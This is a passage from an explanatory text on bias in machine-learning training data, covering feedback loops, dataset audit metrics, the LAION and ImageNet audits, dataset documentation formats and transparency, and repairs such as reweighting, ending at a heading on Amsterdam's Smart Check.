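*Data Feedback Loops* explains more generally that amplification depends largely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. In the earlier photographs of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men. If an image generator also showed men 33% of the time, its successors would inherit roughly the same share, and the loop would preserve the bias. If it always showed women, the majority, the next training set would contain no male cooks. Optimising a model to give the most probable answer therefore makes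 the loop more likely to amplify bias.

Fresh human data limit the growth. Suppose each model exaggerates the gap in its training data by 10%, and a share *h* of every new training set is human data with the original gap. Then

next gap = *h* × original gap + (1 − *h*) × 1.1 × current gap.

With no human data, the gap is 61% larger after five generations and keeps growing. If half the data are human, the gap never exceeds its original size by more than 11%. If only a tenth of the data are human, it can approach ten times its original size. Real models won't follow such a simple rule, but Wyllie and colleagues also found that mixing real and synthetic data equally greatly slowed the decline.

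Human data can only bring the bias back towards the level in human data. If a system works badly for a group, people in that group may stop using it and contribute less data, an effect that Wyllie and colleagues included in their simulations. Developers also need to know which data came from humans, and that becomes harder as AI generates more of the web.

### Datasets that outlast their withdrawal

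Withdrawing a biased dataset does not end its influence, because other people may hold copies, subsets or relabelled versions. In 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of celebrities and other people. Researchers continued to train face recognition models on cleaned-up versions that circulated under other names.

Even if everyone deleted their copies of a dataset, the models trained on it would remain, as with Sony's consent-based photographs. Those models can label or generate training data for other models. In Wyllie and colleagues' chains of classifiers, later generations were not trained on the original labels but still inherited errors from models that were. To remove a dataset's influence, a developer would need to trace its copies, the models trained on it, and the data those models produced.

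## How to audit a dataset for bias

Because a biased dataset is so hard to withdraw, developers should look for faults before they train on it. A *dataset audit* is a systematic examination of what a dataset contains, whom it covers and where its labels came from. A thorough one goes through roughly these steps:

1. Define the population the system will serve and the decision it will inform.
2. Count the people in the data, group by group.
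3. Test the labels, ideally against an independent record of the true outcome.
4. Test how well the features reveal protected attributes.
5. Examine what the data associate with each group, and look for abusive content.
6. Train a model on the data and check it for the faults that the earlier steps suggest.

What counts as a fault depends on the population and how the dataset will be used. A collection of mammograms may be 99% women and still suit a breast screening programme, but chest X-rays with the same imbalance would not suit a general hospital.

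Ceccon and colleagues propose Data Bias Profiles, which provide one measure each for counts, labels and proxies. An auditor can calculate all three from the dataset alone, as long as it records each person's group. When the researchers added one type of bias at a time to their datasets, the matching measure usually rose and the others stayed roughly level.

### Counting who is present

The profile's measure of underrepresentation is the *representation difference*:

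representation difference = advantaged group's share of the data − disadvantaged group's share

In Folktables, the employment dataset, 89% of people are white, so the difference is 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78. This doesn't necessarily indicate bias, because the data come from a US census survey and most Americans are white. A dataset that is half Black and half white has a difference of zero, but it underrepresents Black residents if the city it will serve is 80% Black. Ceccon and colleagues suggest setting acceptable limits according to the target population, but they don't offer any thresholds.

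*The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) describes a tool that compares a dataset with a reference population directly. It is based on total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of the data − share of the population|

For the city, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30% of the records would have to change group for the dataset to match the population.

Auditors also need to count combinations of attributes, because a dataset can be half female and half dark-skinned without including any dark-skinned women. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) uses a score that is close to 1 when a dataset covers its demographic subgroups evenly and close to 0 when some are much smaller than others.

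### Testing the labels

The best test of a label is a better record of the same outcome, such as the medical records that exposed the health-risk algorithm. Without one, an auditor can only look for indirect signs. Ceccon and colleagues propose the *separation difference*. The auditor trains a model on part of the data and uses it to score everyone else, then compares pairs of people, one with a positive label and one with a negative label. The model ranks a pair correctly if the person with the positive label scores higher. Let R(A, B) be the share of pairs it ranks correctly when the positive person comes from group A and the negative person from group B. If A is the advantaged group, then

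separation difference = ½ × [R(A, B) − R(B, A) + R(A, A) − R(B, B)].

This metric measures how much more reliably the model ranks group A's positives above other people than it does group B's. Wrong labels in group B should increase it, because the model then has trouble telling B's positives from B's negatives and may also score the whole group lower.

In the earlier hiring example, a model that can infer each person's group scores everyone in A at 60% and everyone in B at 48%, because some of B's labels are wrong. R(A, B) is therefore 1 and R(B, A) is 0. All the scores within each group are tied, so the other two terms cancel, and the separation difference is 0.5.

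But it would also be 0.5 if only 48% of group B were qualified and every label were correct. Both situations produce identical datasets, so no calculation on the data alone can show whether the labels are biased. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

The measure can also raise a false alarm when the features describe one group less clearly. In the earlier test-score example, the test separated qualified from unqualified people better in group A, so ranking everyone by that test gives a separation difference of about 0.06, even though every label was correct.

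The measure can also miss label bias. If the hiring model can't infer the group, it scores everyone at 54%, so all the pairs are tied and the difference is zero even though the labels are still wrong. In the researchers' tests on COMPAS, the measure barely rose as they flipped more labels. Weak proxies may be the reason, but the measure did rise on Folktables, where the proxies are about as weak.

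A large separation difference is therefore a reason to look for outside evidence. An auditor could ask experts to relabel a random sample without knowing anyone's group, or follow up with some of the people in the dataset to learn what happened to them. Ceccon and colleagues recommend looking for several possible labels and choosing between them with help from experts in the field.

### Testing for proxies

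To measure proxies, the auditor trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other features:

proxy strength = P(a random member of the group scores higher than a random non-member)

As in the earlier experiments, a score of 0.5 means the prediction is no better than guessing. The score can help a developer decide whether deleting features is worthwhile. In the Adult income data, where marital status can be predicted almost perfectly from other features (0.99), deleting its strongest proxy made the model much fairer. In Folktables, where race is harder to predict (0.68), deleting its strongest proxy made almost no difference.

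Strong proxies do not always cause harm. The chest X-rays revealed patients' sex almost perfectly, yet with the original labels the equal opportunity gap was only 0.01. A low score can hide a proxy that affects few people. If 2% of women's CVs name a women's college and nothing else distinguishes the sexes, proxy strength is only 0.51, but a hiring model could still mark down all of those women. The result also depends on the auditor's classifier, since a simple one may miss patterns that a larger model would find.

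### Searching LAION for abusive content

Web-scale datasets rarely record the demographic groups of the people in them, and their labels are captions written by unknown web users. Auditors therefore search them for abusive content and for words that appear unusually often with certain groups of people. The best-studied case is LAION-400M, a list of links to about 400 million captioned web images that the nonprofit LAION released in 2021.

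Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) began their audit in *Multimodal datasets* with LAION's own search page. Harmless queries such as "Asian", "aunty" and "school girl" returned disturbing results, many of them pornographic. The search software could have caused this, so they also checked the captions and web addresses for seven words, including "porn", "sex" and "hot". The table shows how many captions contained each search term and how many of those entries also contained one of the seven words.

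| Search term | Captions | Also contained a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the whole dataset was sexually explicit. But the keyword check was crude. If it matched strings of letters rather than whole words, it would have counted "photo", which contains "hot". LAION's filter rated 79% of the flagged "desi" images as unlikely to be explicit, so either the filter missed many explicit images or the keywords flagged many that weren't explicit.

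For a later audit, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, took 100,000 captions from each of the files that make up LAION-400M and a larger successor, LAION-2B-en. That gave them 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions. They ran these through pysentimiento, a program that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, targeted at someone or aggressive, and calculated

hate content rate = 100 × captions with any of these probabilities above 0.5 ÷ captions sampled.

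The central estimates were 0.298% for the smaller dataset and 0.344% for the larger one, a relative rise of 15%, or about five more captions in every 10,000. The paper's figure of nearly 12% is cautious because it compares the high end of the first estimate with the low end of the second. At a rate of 0.344%, LAION-2B-en contains roughly 8 million such captions.

The samples were large and the rate varied little between files, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But the dataset's size may not be the cause, because LAION's team had also loosened the filter that checks whether a caption matches its image. The detection program may also be biased. The researchers knew of no tests of its accuracy on different varieties of English, and they cite earlier work showing that classifiers trained on hate speech datasets flag tweets in African American English more often. An auditor's tool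 can therefore have the kind of bias the auditor is looking for.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's datasets contained links to child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the datasets on the eve of the report's release, according to Fortune (2023). ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that a cleaned version followed eight months later. LAION says it removed 2,236 links that matched lists of known or suspected abuse material, which left about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. Removing those links would have done little about the stereotyped captions that the earlier auditors found.

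### Labelling everyone in LAION-400M

For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used software to find people in every image they could still download, about 91% of the original dataset, rather than relying on samples or keywords. They also used software to label each person's apparent gender and race. After they discarded figures too small to classify, about 200 million remained. About 42% were labeled as men and 35% as women. About 28% were labeled as white, four times the share of the next largest group, Black people, but the software could not classify the race of more than half.

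The researchers then collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime and calculated

relative change = group's share of these images ÷ its share of all images − 1.

The figure was +206% for people who appeared Middle Eastern, +57% for men, +51% for Black people and −22% for white people. A caption can mention crime without calling the person in the picture a criminal, since that person may be a victim or a police officer. A model that learns from which words and pictures appear together could still pick up the association.

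### ImageNet's person categories

ImageNet is a collection of 14 million labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train and test image recognition. Its creators took 21,841 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, searched the web for pictures of each, and paid online workers to confirm the matches. Of these categories, 2,832 described people. They included slurs, along with labels such as "debtor" that nobody could verify from a photograph.

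*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), by a team that included some of ImageNet's creators, audited that dataset's person categories. Twelve graduate students flagged every category that was offensive or, like a religion, could cause offence when applied to someone. Online workers then rated how easily the remaining categories brought a picture to mind, from 1 to 5, and the researchers recommended training only on those that scored at least 4.

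| Result | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Suitable for training | 158 | 133,697 |

The rating was an imperfect test of whether a photograph can show that someone belongs to a category. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, presumably because people could picture their own daughters. Checking each picture separately would not have solved the problem either. A search for "Bahamian" tends to return people in traditional costume, so the collection would still be a stereotype even if a worker correctly confirmed every picture.

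The audit changed the official dataset. The team had disabled full downloads in January 2019, according to ImageNet's web page about the project, *Towards Fairer Datasets*. In March 2021, ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 categories, slightly more than the 2,674 in the paper.

However, few developers switched to the new version. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, checked 65 models from a popular online library, all trained on some version of the full dataset. Only one used the cleaned version, although 20 of the models were newer than that version. Most of the others used the 2011 version or copies that Google and Microsoft had made for themselves.

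In the cleaned version, Luccioni and Crawford still found 25,593 images from removed categories under other labels, and all the pictures labeled "rapper" showed Black men. The audit had concentrated on category names, so it kept "rapper", which is neither offensive nor hard to picture.

### Checking a trained model

Finding a stereotype in a dataset doesn't show that a model will learn it. Girrbach and colleagues tested whether models learn gender stereotypes, using more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor". For each word, they compared the share of women in the matching pictures with how strongly versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M associated the word with women. A linear fit explained between 57% and 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test images. For two versions of Stable Diffusion trained on a larger LAION collection, the figure was about 64%.

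The training data therefore predict much of how a model associates roles with women. But these percentages don't show whether the model amplified the bias, because doubling every imbalance would also produce a perfect linear fit. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that no theory yet predicts a model's bias from the composition of its data. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in a profession in proportion to their share of the workforce. Matching that share in the training data is not enough, and according to the paper, no known training method reliably produces the result. An auditor therefore has to test the trained model as well as the dataset.

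Such tests can mislead in several ways. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined models that predict which questions a student will answer correctly. For one model, the bias on the worst-affected skill was five times the overall figure. The most accurate model had the largest bias, so the paper recommends a new audit after every upgrade. In one dataset, differences by age were statistically significant for every type of model, but not after a correction for the number of tests. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on an unbiased model has a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

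The choice of test images also affects an audit's results. Developers often filter training images with models that score how attractive or appealing a picture is. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reports that simple tests with synthetic images gave the wrong direction and size for these models' bias. On real faces, the remaining bias was weak and varied between scoring models.

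### When nobody recorded people's groups

Most of these checks require knowing which group each person belongs to, and that information is often missing. In one of the student datasets, socio-economic status was missing for 71% of students. If the other 29% were unrepresentative, the audit could be misleading as well as incomplete.

Privacy law can make the information harder to collect. The EU's data protection rules forbid organisations from processing data on ethnicity, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, although this ban does not cover sex or age.

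When a dataset doesn't record which group people belong to, auditors often guess from names or faces. Names are weak evidence where groups share them, as many Black and white Americans share surnames. Even fairly accurate guesses can seriously distort an audit of a small group. Suppose 10 of every 100 people belong to group B, and a classifier puts one person in ten in the wrong group. It recognises 9 of the 10 people in B but also assigns 9 of the other 90 to B. The auditor therefore counts 18 people in B, half of whom don't belong to it. If a model's error rate is really 10 points higher for group B, the auditor will measure a gap of only about 5 points. This assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the model's, but in practice a blurred face may be hard for both.

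Girrbach and colleagues' race classifier was 87.4% accurate on images that three other models had all labelled the same way. These images were probably easier than average. On a separate set of 648 images, the classifier agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.64 against 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the annotators were also guessing from appearance, so their agreement with the classifier doesn't show how often its labels match how people describe themselves.

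Luccioni and Crawford argue that labelling people's identity from photographs without consent takes away their right to define themselves, however accurate the labels are. They prefer datasets in which people agree to take part and describe themselves, as participants did for Sony's FHIBE. An auditor of a web dataset can't ask 200 million strangers to do that, so the auditor has to either guess their identities or not measure them at all. Girrbach and colleagues guessed, but they share the gender and race labels only on request and for research on bias.

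### Auditing the data or the outputs

Because the training data of most leading models are secret, outsiders can usually test only the outputs. Companies could let auditors run tests on private data remotely, as the city of Amsterdam did, but few do. Even open data can be expensive to audit because of its size. LAION-2B-en, for example, takes up 6.2 terabytes. If the audited party selects the sample, it can distort the result, whether the audit examines data or outputs. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) lists biased sampling among the known forms of manipulation.

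Testing a finished system's outputs is the more direct way to establish that it treats groups differently, and it requires no access to the training data. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares the people in generated pictures with US population statistics. It leaves open whether a generator should match those figures, since a school district, for example, might want pictures to show more Black lawyers than the 5% in the profession.

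An output audit covers only the inputs that someone thought to try, and it can't show why a difference exists. Biderman and colleagues write that when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 showed mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more diverse but left the model's bias intact. An auditor who saw only the new pictures could have concluded that the company had fixed the model.

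Before anyone trained the model, an audit of the training data could have shown whether pictures captioned "CEO" were mostly of white men. It would not have revealed the added words or how often users who asked for a CEO would see a woman.

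## Dataset documentation and whether it is used

No calculation on a dataset alone can show whether its labels are biased, but its creators usually know who chose the labels and why. If they write this down, later users can judge the risk of bias. The best-known format for this is the *datasheet*, a structured document in which the creators state how and why they made the dataset, what it contains and how others should use it.

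In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where manufacturers supply one with every component, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because real components depart from the textbook ideal, and a departure that is harmless in one circuit can make another fail. Datasets can also suit one purpose and not another, but machine learning had no standard way to document them.

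Datasheets for datasets are less standardized than those for electronic components. Manufacturers test components according to international standards, which close to 20,000 experts help to write, so engineers can compare two capacitors' test results directly. *TEDI* (2025), which presents a method for comparing dataset documentation, notes that no global standard specifies what such documentation must include. A dataset's creators decide what to write in its datasheet, and Gebru and colleagues do not intend the datasheet as proof of what the dataset contains.

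They propose more than 50 questions in seven groups:

- *Motivation*: why the creators made the dataset, and who paid for it.
- *Composition*: what each example represents, which labels and groups of people the data include, and what is missing.
- *Collection*: how and when the creators gathered the data, what they paid the workers, and whether the people in the data consented.
- *Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling*: what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
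- *Uses*: what the dataset is good for, and what nobody should use it for.
- *Distribution*: who can have the dataset, and under what licence.
- *Maintenance*: who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions.

The dataset's creators answer the questions. Gebru and colleagues advise them to read the whole list before they collect anything, then answer each group of questions at the matching stage of the work. They oppose automating the answers because they want creators to reconsider their choices as they write.

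The researchers revised the list of questions after trials with product teams at two large US technology companies. Teams tended to avoid the section that held all the legal and ethical questions, so the researchers spread those questions across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with questions about facts.

### Five entries for a hiring dataset

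Suppose a retailer has 20,000 old applications for store manager jobs and wants to use them to train a model to shortlist new applicants. The datasheet for those applications might include the following five entries.

| Section | Entry | Does it expose label bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | We made this dataset to train a model that finds people who will do the job well. | Not by itself |
| Composition | Half the applicants are men and half are women. The label is "suitable" for 60% of the men and 48% of the women. | It gives a clue |
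| Collection | Regional managers chose the labels after reading the applications. Nobody compared the labels with later job performance. | Yes, it shows the risk |
| Preprocessing | We removed names, photographs and sex. | No |
| Maintenance | The data team corrects errors every month. | No |

The collection entry is the most useful. Read with the motivation entry, it shows that the company wants to predict job performance but has labels that record managers' opinions. This doesn't prove that the managers were prejudiced, but a reader can see what to check. The composition entry shows a difference between men and women but not its cause. The preprocessing entry could even mislead a reader who doesn't know about proxies into thinking that removing sex from the data solved the problem.

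The retailer could easily leave out the crucial entry without being dishonest. Gebru and colleagues ask whether each example has a label and, if so, for a description of it. "Each application is marked suitable or unsuitable" would be a sufficient answer. They also ask how the data were acquired, but they ask whether anyone validated the data only if people reported them about themselves or they were inferred. They list film ratings as "directly observable" data, so the retailer could reasonably put its managers' ratings in the same category and never mention that nobody had checked them.

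A clear entry also helps only readers who recognise the problem. The developer of the health-risk algorithm and the rest of the industry already knew that its label was medical spending, so a datasheet that stated this would have given them no new information.

### Shorter and machine-readable formats

Several other formats are less comprehensive than datasheets or serve a narrower purpose. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) describes data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, as the first specialised format for language data. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) compare data statements with dataset nutrition labels, named after food labels, in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. *Data Cards* (2022) provides a template for structured summaries.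 In 2024, the industry and academic consortium MLCommons released Croissant, a machine-readable format.

| Format | What it records | Main readers | Cost to the creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The dataset's whole history | Anyone choosing or reusing a dataset | Long answers, written by hand |
| Data statement | Whose language the data contain, including speakers' demographics and language variety | People who build or test language systems | They must find out who the speakers were |
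| Nutrition label | The dataset's "ingredients" and anomalies, with alerts about licences and possible harms | Data scientists searching for a dataset | Less writing than a datasheet, but still manual |
| Data card | The source and date of each collection, and what the creators included or excluded | People deciding whether to use a dataset | A separate entry for each collection method |
| Croissant | Files, columns and licence, plus optional responsible-AI fields | Search engines and training software | Low for the structure, higher for the optional fields |

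Of these, a data statement would be the most useful for the African American English in web text, because it would record whether native speakers wrote the text. It would also be the hardest to write, since nobody knows who wrote most web pages.

Croissant's responsible-AI fields cover, among other things, how the creators collected and labelled the data, who the labellers were, and which biases and limitations are known. With this information in a standard form, a developer could search thousands of datasets for those that describe their labellers. *TEDI* notes that extracting such information from ordinary prose is slow. Software can identify a file's columns from the file itself but not who chose the labels, so a person still has to fill in the fields that matter most for bias. Software also can't check whether the answers are true, only whether a field has been completed.

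Language models can do some of the documentation work. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) uses them to extract details such as recommended uses and collection methods from text about a dataset. This makes existing information easier to find, but it can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. It also removes the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted.

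### How much creators write

Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and datasets, gives creators a template for a *dataset card*, a page that describes a dataset. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed all 24,065 datasets on the platform in March 2023. Of these, 58% had a card, but nearly half of those cards were blank, so only 31% of the datasets had any documentation.

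Datasets that people use are better documented. The documented 31% of datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% of the cards had some content in all five main sections of the template, compared with 8% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

These figures fit a common objection to documentation, that creators do unpaid work that benefits strangers. Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet takes time, but reply that it can save creators from answering the same questions repeatedly. That is a good reason to document a popular dataset, but not one that nobody asks about. In a company, staff whose managers judge them by product launches may not have time to document either kind.

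Even in the cards of the 100 most popular datasets, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. The researchers used software to detect whether each section had any content, so a single vague sentence would count as completing it.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 Hugging Face dataset cards more closely. Ten of the template's 19 subsections were empty in at least 57% of the cards. Only 18% of cards explained who had produced the source data, which readers need to know to judge whose language or opinions a model would learn. Both studies describe the platform as it was around 2023, and it has grown much larger since.

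### Whether engineers notice more

Documentation can reduce bias only if it changes what people do. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested part of this with a randomised experiment on 23 people who worked with machine learning or were learning it. They received a request from a fictional chain of jewellery shops for face recognition to identify repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior", along with 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. Boyd had deliberately made the sample unbalanced, so that 71% of the photographs appeared to show men and 89% white people.

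Eleven of the 23 participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Everyone had about 25 minutes to explore the material and plan what to do next, thinking aloud while Boyd recorded their voices and screens. The participants with datasheets noticed ethical problems earlier and more often. They also relied on the datasheet extensively when trying to understand the problems they had noticed.

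This is encouraging, but the datasheet was unusually helpful. It included a warning that the data came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, whereas most real cards contain very little about bias. The experiment therefore shows only that engineers can benefit from a good warning when they get one. The participants also had no manager or launch date, and noticing a problem is easier than persuading a company to delay a product. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

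Heger and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and afterwards. The participants thought documentation was useful, mainly for finding datasets and helping new colleagues, but they did not connect the questions with fairness or possible harms. They paid more attention to whether they had permission to use a dataset than to whether they should use it. They often struggled to judge what an outsider would need to know, and when they couldn't answer a question, they usually didn't ask anyone for help.

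Heger and colleagues caution that their study did not test datasheets as the designers intended them to be used. Participants received every question at once in a Word document, without the advice about when to answer each one, but many companies would probably introduce datasheets similarly. The researchers recommend explaining more explicitly how a property of the data could harm someone and what to do about it. For the retailer, a better question might be "Who decided each label, and what would show that they were wrong?"

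The participants also wanted as much automation as possible, which conflicts with Gebru and colleagues' view that documentation is valuable for the effort it requires. A sensible division would automate counts and file formats and leave questions about purpose and labels to people. But making people type the answers will not achieve much if, like these participants, they don't connect the questions with harm.

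#### Writing it before collecting the data

The practitioners described datasets that already existed, as is usual. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) calls documentation "primarily a reflective process" for this reason. By the time the retailer writes that nobody compared the labels with job performance, it may be too late to collect the performance records.

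Reading the questions in advance, as Gebru and colleagues recommend, would help. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) goes further and proposes that dataset creators write a requirements specification, as software engineers do before they build a program. In its template, creators record why the data is needed, what it should not be used for, where it should come from, whom they consulted, and how they resolved conflicts between those people's needs. A retailer that completed the template first would have to decide how to recognise a good store manager before settling for old ratings. An auditor could also compare the finished dataset with the specification. But when a developer finds data on the web or in a company's files, a specification can't change how people made it.

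### What leading developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many purposes. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its training data, including its five largest sources of licensed data. Five cover the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, and whether outsiders can access or reproduce it. The table shows the share of indicators that each company satisfied.

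| Company | How it acquired the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Without IBM, the average for the data's properties would be about 8%. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download the models in this comparison, but the only property they disclosed was the size of the training data. The companies have since released newer models, and their disclosures may have changed.

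In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), companies averaged 20% on data. The indicators have since changed, so the figures don't show a trend, but secrecy about training data is not new. The overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stricter questions could explain part of that fall, since only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing some information. Companies have also become less willing to take part. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, and that one company said its team was too busy.

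A company can score high on the index without having fair data or even checking whether they are fair. None of the indicators on training data covers which groups of people appear in the data or what the data associate with them. The index does cover how companies process their data, and full disclosure would reveal the quality filters that can discard text written in a dialect.

#### Datasets too large to describe

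Some developers might object that a dataset of hundreds of billions of words is too large for anyone to describe. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, since someone who collects text from websites usually cannot ask the writers about themselves.

But a dataset's size is a good reason to describe it approximately, not to leave it undocumented. Developers don't need to know every writer to describe their own decisions, such as which archives they used, which languages they kept and which filters they ran. Wan and colleagues made this easier by asking for only the five largest sources of each type. Outsiders have described very large datasets in audits of C4 and LAION-400M, and a developer with its own data and computers could do the same at less expense.

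#### Lawsuits

The legal objection to disclosure is stronger, because a company that lists its sources tells copyright holders whom to sue. Wan and colleagues think current copyright cases discourage disclosure, and they note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Gebru and colleagues had warned earlier that a datasheet could expose its creator to legal risks or reveal trade secrets.

IBM's perfect score shows that at least one company can fully disclose its data. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' own choices explain much of the difference between them, but the companies' incentives also differ. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know whether a model carries legal risks. A company that trained on disputed books and sells to the public has more to lose from disclosure and fewer customers who ask about its data. Such companies may have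 less choice about disclosure as laws begin to require summaries of training data.

### Disclosure without repair

Organisations can also use documentation as an excuse to keep using biased data. Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, argue that documentation helps an organisation follow the correct procedures but does not make the data fairer. The retailer could publish all five entries, cite them as evidence of responsible practice, and still train its model on the managers' opinions.

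A candid datasheet can help the next user avoid a mistake, though Gebru and colleagues do not present datasheets as a complete solution to bias. Sony's datasheet for FHIBE, for example, states that the dataset includes too few older people, so a developer who uses it for testing knows to look elsewhere for more.

Whether the retailer acts on its datasheet depends on who reads it. If a manager must approve the dataset before anyone trains a model, and can refuse, the collection entry gives that manager a reason to ask for better labels. The same entry could help a rejected applicant show that the retailer knew its labels were unreliable, which gives the retailer a reason to either fix the labels or leave the entry out.

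## Repairing a biased dataset, and what happened in Amsterdam

If the retailer's manager refuses to approve the old applications, the data team can try to repair them. The right repair depends on what is wrong with the data.

| Repair | What the developer does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more | Adds examples from an underrepresented group | The new labels come from the same biased source |
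| Relabel | Changes labels that seem wrong | Nobody knows which ones are wrong |
| Choose another target | Replaces the label with something closer to what matters | Nobody recorded anything better |
| Remove proxies | Deletes features that reveal the group | Other features reveal it too, or the deleted ones were relevant |
| Rebalance | Duplicates some examples and drops others | The copied examples don't resemble the people the data got wrong |
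| Reweight | Gives some examples more influence than others | The groups' true rates differ, or the errors follow a pattern that the weights ignore |

More photographs improved the smile detector, and a new target nearly doubled the share of Black patients the health-care model ranked as high-risk. Both repairs needed information the original dataset lacked. The last three repairs in the table only rearrange existing data, so they are cheaper but rely more on assumptions.

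### Four repairs on ten applicants

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) illustrates the problem with ten job applicants. The employer accepted four of the five men (80%) and two of the five women (40%). The problem is the gap between these rates, so balancing the number of men and women would change nothing, because the groups are already equal in size.

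*Reweighting* gives some training examples more influence than others to offset a bias in the data. The standard formula is

weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label).

The numerator is the share of the data that a combination of group and label, such as accepted women, would have if group and label were unrelated. The denominator is its actual share.

| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
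|---|---|---|---|
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 2 | 2 |
| Women, accepted | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 0.67 | 2 |

After weighting, the acceptance rate is 60% for both sexes. The model then trains as usual, except that an error on an accepted woman counts twice as much as an error on an accepted man. Fairness toolkits such as AIF360 include the method.

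The other repairs can reach the same 60%. To relabel, the developer ranks the applicants with a model, then changes the most promising rejected woman to "accepted" and the least promising accepted man to "rejected". To rebalance, the developer copies one accepted woman and one rejected man, and drops one rejected woman and one accepted man. When a training method can't use weights, developers usually rebalance instead.

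Deleting the sex column works less well here because the type of job is a proxy for sex. All three applicants for jobs in education were women, and the employer rejected them all. In experiments on real data, Kamiran and Calders found that discrimination fell with little loss of accuracy when they relabelled the data or rebalanced it by copying or dropping borderline cases first.

#### What reweighting assumes

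The formula treats any link between group and label as a fault. In the earlier hiring example, where the data list 60% of group A and 48% of group B as qualified, reweighting gives both groups a rate of 54%. That leads to the right decisions if 60% of each group is really qualified. If the labels were correct, the weights would be the same, but the model would overestimate group B's chances of being qualified.

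Reweighting also leaves every wrong label in place. Suppose the retailer's managers judged most women fairly but rejected all those who had taken a career break. Giving more weight to the accepted women would make the acceptance rates match, but the model would still reject women with career breaks, because none of the accepted women had one.

The reweighting formula equalises rates only in the training data. A model's predictions can still differ between groups, especially if the model is later used on a different mix of people. This limit is relevant to Amsterdam, where the city repaired a model with reweighting and then used it on real people.

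### Why Amsterdam built Smart Check

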